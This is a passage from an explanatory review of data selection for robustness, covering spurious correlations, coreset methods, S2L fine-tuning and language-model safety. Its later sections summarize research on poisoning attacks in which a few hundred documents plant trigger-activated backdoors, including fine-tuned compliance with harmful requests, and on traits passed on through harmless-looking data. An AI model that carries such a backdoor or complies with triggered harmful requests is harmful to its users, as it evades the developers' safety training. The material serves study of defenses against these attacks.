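Mirzasoleiman's group also built a benchmark, SpuCo, on which SPARE and its rivals perform much worse. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* that such methods usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet. When they started from an untrained network instead, SPARE's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 50.6 percent, which is about chance. Balancing the groups exactly, using their true labels, did no better. In the earlier results, rebalancing probably helped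 the model use bird features it had already learned, since it could not teach an untrained model to recognize waterbirds from so small a dataset.

Joshi and colleagues also made a larger dataset, SpuCoAnimals, with two classes of bird and two of dog. Each class has 10,000 pictures with the usual background and 500 without it, which is enough to train a network from scratch. SPARE raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5 to 31.2 percent, more than twice the score of the other methods that had to infer the groups, but guessing among four classes would score 25 percent. Balancing the groups using their true labels reached only 41.1 percent, or 49.1 percent with data augmentation (random variations of the training pictures). SPARE also lowered average accuracy from 84.6 to 46.8 percent.

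A revised version of the study, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), found that methods that infer groups work poorly when the model learns the spurious feature late. SPARE's theory explains why. If the model has not yet learned the background after two passes, its outputs cannot be used to sort pictures by background. All the methods in the study did worse with more groups or classes.

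### A small group with wrong labels in it

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 pictures labeled "waterbird", and 950 of them show a waterbird on water. The other 50 have land in the background. Of these, 40 show real waterbirds, such as ducks on lawns, and 10 show mislabeled sparrows.

| Treatment | Ducks on land, share of training | Mislabeled sparrows, share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data alone | 4% | 1% |
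| Sample both clusters equally | 40% | 10% |
| Drop the small cluster | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the 10 sparrows, then sample equally | 50% | 0% |

Equal sampling shows the model each of the 50 pictures ten times as often, including the mistakes. Dropping the cluster removes every mistake, but also the only 40 pictures from which the model could learn that waterbirds sometimes leave the water. A weight between these two extremes would still leave four ducks for every sparrow, because it would apply equally to every picture in the cluster.

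The model's early outputs cannot separate them either, because at that stage the model relies on the background and gives about the same output for a duck on a lawn as for a sparrow on a lawn. When they share a label, they also push the model in about the same direction. EPIC deletes only isolated examples, so it might well leave all 50 in place. It would be more likely to delete the single picture of a duck on snow.

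Joshi and colleagues measured how much a few wrong labels reduce accuracy. They used pictures of colored digits, with 99.5 percent of each class in its usual color, and mislabeled one picture in a thousand. Almost every mislabeled picture comes from the large group of its true class and joins a small group of the wrong class. Since the small groups make up 0.5 percent of a class, roughly one in six of their members has a wrong label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 76.8 to 64.2 percent with balanced groups, and from 74.8 to 56.9 percent with GroupDRO, a method that puts extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss.

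### Separating rare examples from mistakes

Selecting difficult examples brings in both rare and mislabeled ones. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five scores of difficulty or unusualness on ten datasets. One of the scores came from a paper Mirzasoleiman co-wrote. They did not test her group's CRAIG or CREST methods, so their results are less relevant to those methods than to the general claim that selection improves robustness.

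In the experiments, no single rule for choosing which examples to keep worked on every dataset. When 40 percent of Waterbirds was kept, worst-group accuracy was 74.6 percent with the hardest examples, 58.2 percent with a random selection and 30.2 percent with the easiest. On CelebA the order reversed, with 38.3 percent for the hardest examples, 58.9 percent for a random selection and 79.0 percent for the easiest.

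Models trained on very small subsets of the hardest examples did poorly, even though those subsets had the best balance of groups. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. Models trained on the hardest examples from each group did worse than models trained on random ones. The researchers suggest that the hardest examples include mislabeled pictures and others too odd to learn from. Leaving out the hardest 3 percent made the small subsets less balanced but in several cases improved worst-group accuracy.

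One alternative is to prune the large group and leave the small one alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) cite Mulchandani and Kim's finding, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, that even a few pictures with an obvious background and a hard-to-recognize bird can make a model rely on the background. Mulchandani and Kim prune such pictures. In the example, this would remove some of the 950 and keep all 40 ducks on land, but it would also keep the 10 sparrows.

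Fazla and Hashemi argue that the usual difficulty scores mostly measure the background. When they removed the scenery behind a bird, its score changed greatly. They therefore train two models. The first gives extra weight to the examples it already gets right, so it learns the background. The second trains with the first model's predictions added to its own, which pushes it to learn what the background cannot explain, namely the bird. Each picture then has separate difficulty scores for its background and its bird.

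Using both scores, they chose a tenth of Waterbirds, about 480 pictures. A normal model trained on these had a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than one trained on the full dataset. This is good evidence from outside Mirzasoleiman's research group that training on a subset can work better than training on the full dataset, at least for the group where a model does worst.

Two scores could in principle also separate the ducks from the sparrows. A duck on a lawn should be hard for the background model but fairly easy for the bird model. A sparrow mislabeled "waterbird" should be hard for both.

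Trusted data can also supply the missing information. *SAGE* (2026) cleans poisoned datasets by comparing them with verified examples, and Yang and colleagues expect a small set of clean pairs would let SafeCLIP withstand many more poisons. A person could also check the small cluster by hand, which in the example means looking at 50 pictures instead of 1,000. That would catch the sparrows, but not a poisoned duck with a correct label and altered pixels that look normal.

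## Data selection and the safety of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which learn from a single labeled dataset. Language models learn in stages, with different data at each one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mirzasoleiman's claim could hold at one stage and fail at another. Also, a subset of the training data that improves performance does not necessarily make the model safer.

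### Choosing fine-tuning examples with a small model

Comparing gradients, as CRAIG does, takes a lot of computation when a model has billions of parameters. *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, by Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), uses a signal that takes much less. It trains a small model on the data and records the model's loss on each example at several points during training. The loss may fall at once on a routine sum but slowly on a long word problem. S2L clusters examples whose losses follow similar paths, then draws the same number at random from each cluster, as far as cluster sizes allow. XMAS later did much the same with attention patterns.

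Yang and colleagues prove that examples with similar loss paths on the small model have similar gradients in the large one. They assume that the loss is roughly quadratic and that each example's loss follows a similar path in both models. They also bound how far training on the subset can end up from the full-data solution. The bound grows with the difference in size between the largest and smallest clusters, because sampling equally from clusters of different sizes changes the mix of examples. The guarantee is therefore weakest on unbalanced data, where rebalancing might help most.

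The main test of S2L used MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics problems with solutions. A model with 410 million parameters did better on average when trained on 30,000 examples chosen by S2L, or 11 percent of the dataset, than when trained on the full dataset. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each selected example about 26 times instead of three, and selection reduced the amount of data but not the training computation. With 30,000 examples, none of the rival selection methods beat random choice.

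A larger model, Phi-2, has 2.7 billion parameters. Its average scores on six mathematics tests show how much of the benefit came from selection:

| Fine-tuning data for Phi-2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| 50,000 random examples | 54.1% |
| 50,000 examples chosen by S2L | 57.3% |
| All 262,040 examples | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on any 50,000 examples. S2L added another 3.2 points, enough to nearly match the full dataset.

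To save training time, the researchers also trained the models on half of the data for the usual number of passes. Phi-3-mini's average accuracy was 65.4 percent, against 65.2 with all the data. Llama-2-7B's average fell from 50.4 to 48.2 percent. As with minority groups, the average obscures a specific failure. The whole drop came from one test, SimulEq, where the model's accuracy fell from 50.2 to 31.9 percent.

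S2L is good evidence that careful selection can help in fine-tuning, at least on models of the size common in 2024. Its experiments covered mathematics and radiology reports, with models of up to seven billion parameters. They did not cover reinforcement learning, which has since become central to training reasoning models.

### Where less data helps and where it does not

Mirzasoleiman has since worked on a theory that distinguishes the three stages. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) study a model that solves small regression problems. Each prompt lists inputs x and outputs y = ⟨w, x⟩, and the model has to work out the hidden weights w, which change from prompt to prompt. If the input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 5, then w is (3, 5).

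In pretraining, the inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The directions with little variation represent skills the model lacks. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on every intermediate step toward w. The theory's substitute for reinforcement learning scores only the final answer after several steps, and it omits the sampling of different answers that real reinforcement learning depends on.

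The pretrained model makes its largest errors in the neglected directions, so the examples that are hard for it are the ones that teach it something new. This supports choosing challenging examples for fine-tuning. But every output in this setting is exactly right, whereas an example in a real dataset may be hard because it contains a mistake. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds that a correct problem can also be too hard, and that the useful problems are those a given model solves only some of the time.

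Extra fine-tuning data can cause harmful interference. With few prompts, fine-tuning changes the model in only a few directions and leaves the rest of the pretrained solution intact. More prompts affect more directions, including ones the model had already learned well. Suppose inputs normally have a variance of 1 in one of these familiar directions but only 0.1 in the fine-tuning data. The model learns to amplify the weaker signal. On ordinary inputs, its estimate in that direction is then about ten times as large as the one it learned to produce in fine-tuning.

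Javanmard and colleagues simulated this with 400 directions, half of them neglected in pretraining. As they added prompts, the error fell and then rose. With strong interference, the error stayed above its earlier minimum even with very large amounts of data.

Training on final answers alone has a different problem, which is that errors compound from step to step. Over eight steps, an error that halves each time shrinks to 0.4 percent of its original size, while one that doubles each time grows by a factor of 256. How well pretraining covered the task determines which happens at the start. The training signal almost vanishes in the first case and explodes in the second, so learning needs small training updates and a lot of data. Training on final answers works best on tasks the model has already partly learned, so the theory also supports using large, balanced pretraining data.

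According to the theory, the slogan "less data can be more" applies only to supervised fine-tuning. A small dataset is an advantage there because the model has already learned most of what it needs from a large pretraining dataset. Data selection still matters at the other stages, but mainly for balance and suitable difficulty.

How far this applies to real language models is less certain. Javanmard and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but their model had only 9.5 million parameters and learned from the same artificial regression problems. The S2L results only partly fit the theory. Training on a few well-chosen examples worked well, as the theory predicts, but training on the full dataset did not make Phi-2 or Llama-2 worse.

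### Two safety methods that leave the data alone

Two of the group's 2025 studies examine whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a different kind of safety from the one in Mirzasoleiman's talks. Both report improvements from methods other than choosing better data.

The first starts from a known trade-off between reasoning and safety. Fine-tuning a model to reason often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if it refused them reliably before. Developers can restore the refusals with further training, but that tends to damage the reasoning, an effect other researchers have named the "safety tax".

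Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that filtering is of limited use here because reasoning datasets are already highly curated and unlikely to contain anything unsafe. This is an important limit on the case for data curation. If apparently clean data can make a model less safe, there may be no bad examples to remove. (The paper does not list Xue's OpenAI grant among its funding.)

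Their solution is to restrict how far refusal training can change the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original table of weights W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. With r = 1, the correction to a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights depends on only 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Earlier research suggested that a few directions inside a model largely control refusal, so a small correction might be enough. Ordinary training made much broader changes, altering an effective total of about 40 to 100 directions in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model.

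Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each one on the same harmful requests paired with refusals, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did, while their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the originals. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score, and others improved. A rank-1 LoRA update was enough, and adjusting 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them.

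Their theory suggests that this should work best when the old ability uses many directions, as reasoning presumably does. In a simplified linear model, the damage to the old ability is roughly proportional to the spare rank in the correction divided by the number of directions the ability uses. If the correction has rank 3 and refusal needs one direction, the spare rank is 2. An ability spread over 100 directions then loses about 2 percent, while one spread over four could lose half. Consistent with the theory, LoRA no longer gave a good balance when the researchers tried it on a small model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

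The safety tests used direct requests, including 310 that violate typical usage policies. They did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The result is good evidence that refusal training does not have to ruin reasoning, but not that the refusals would withstand jailbreaks.

The second study concerns models that accept images. Developers often build these by connecting an image encoder to a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Adding even a blank or irrelevant picture can then lead the model to answer requests it would refuse as plain text. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) links this to the distance between a model's internal representations of images and of text.

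Across a handful of models, a larger gap between image and text representations went with more frequent unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. With so few models, that correlation could be due to chance. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers reduced the gap. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the usual training loss, equal to a constant times the average squared distance between the image and text representations. The penalty applies while the model learns to connect images with captions, and the method needs no safety data.

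On LLaVA, a widely used open model, ReGap lowered the average rate of unsafe answers across seven tests from 50.4 to 44.8 percent. The underlying language model, given only text, answered unsafely 12.4 percent of the time, so ReGap closed about 15 percent of the difference. The unsafe rate fell from 68.3 to 52.0 percent on one set of harmful prompts with web images, but only from 59.0 to 58.8 percent on FigStep, which hides harmful requests inside pictures of text. Combining ReGap with a more robust image encoder lowered the average to 33.5 percent. The model's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 49.6 to 48.5.

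Both studies kept the training examples the same and changed how the model learned from them. They show that the group works on language model safety, but they do not test whether data curation makes those models safer. Three lines of outside research from 2025 come closer to testing this, although none was designed to evaluate Mirzasoleiman's view.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The most favorable evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data would keep a model from learning about it. They used harmless biology questions related to biological weapons, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

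Their filter first searches every document for suspicious terms. If it finds at least two, it either removes the document or sends it to a small classifier for further review. The strictest version removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics. Their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing topics, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

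The experiment is strong evidence that choosing training data can make a language model safer in a way that is hard to undo. But it filtered documents by topic instead of using a selection method. The removed documents were not faulty, and many were presumably accurate and useful science. A coreset built to reproduce the full dataset's gradient would be meant to preserve what a model learns from them, so a subset that works well for performance could undermine this kind of safety.

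The filtered models still performed well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply the knowledge that filtering had removed. Filtering also seems to work poorly when the target is bad behavior rather than dangerous knowledge. In earlier studies, models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove, while tendencies such as rudeness or compliance do not depend on any such set.

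### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents however large the training dataset is. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Some of the documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but 100 were too few for the attack to work.

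For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These results support Mirzasoleiman's concern that a few malicious examples can matter in a huge dataset. They also suggest that using a smaller dataset offers little protection by itself. If a developer kept a random tenth of the documents, about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones would remain, probably too few to work. But the attacker could offset this by planting 2,500, still a tiny number compared with the size of the web. And if the developer trained on the smaller set for more passes, each remaining poisoned document would be repeated more often.

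Selection would have to find the poisoned documents, which are far rarer here than in the SafeCLIP experiments. Suppose a detector caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged one clean token in a thousand. On the largest dataset, of 260 billion tokens, it would flag about 260 million clean tokens along with 420,000 poisoned ones. A developer could delete them all and lose only about 0.1% of the dataset, but could not check them by hand for rare, valuable text.

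The danger to finished commercial models is less clear, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full safety training these models receive. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

### Traits in data that looks harmless

Filters and detectors can only catch problems that are detectable in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the text seems to contain nothing to detect, which they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favorite animal and making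 cat puns.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3. A fondness for cats is harmless, but as developers train more models on text written by other models, undesirable traits could spread in the same way.

This limits what data curation can achieve by inspecting examples. A filter could check every sequence and find only numbers. S2L would sort the sequences by how quickly a small model learns them, and that speed has no obvious connection to cats.

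The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, the technique that Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommend for refusal training. They used it on openly written refusals, so their result does not depend on hidden traits. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, which makes the LoRA explanation harder to check for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If this explanation is correct, the same numbers could be safe under one training method and risky under another, so a score based on the data alone could not determine which examples to keep. A developer could still record which model wrote each example and avoid models with unwanted traits, but would need a source other than the text for that information.
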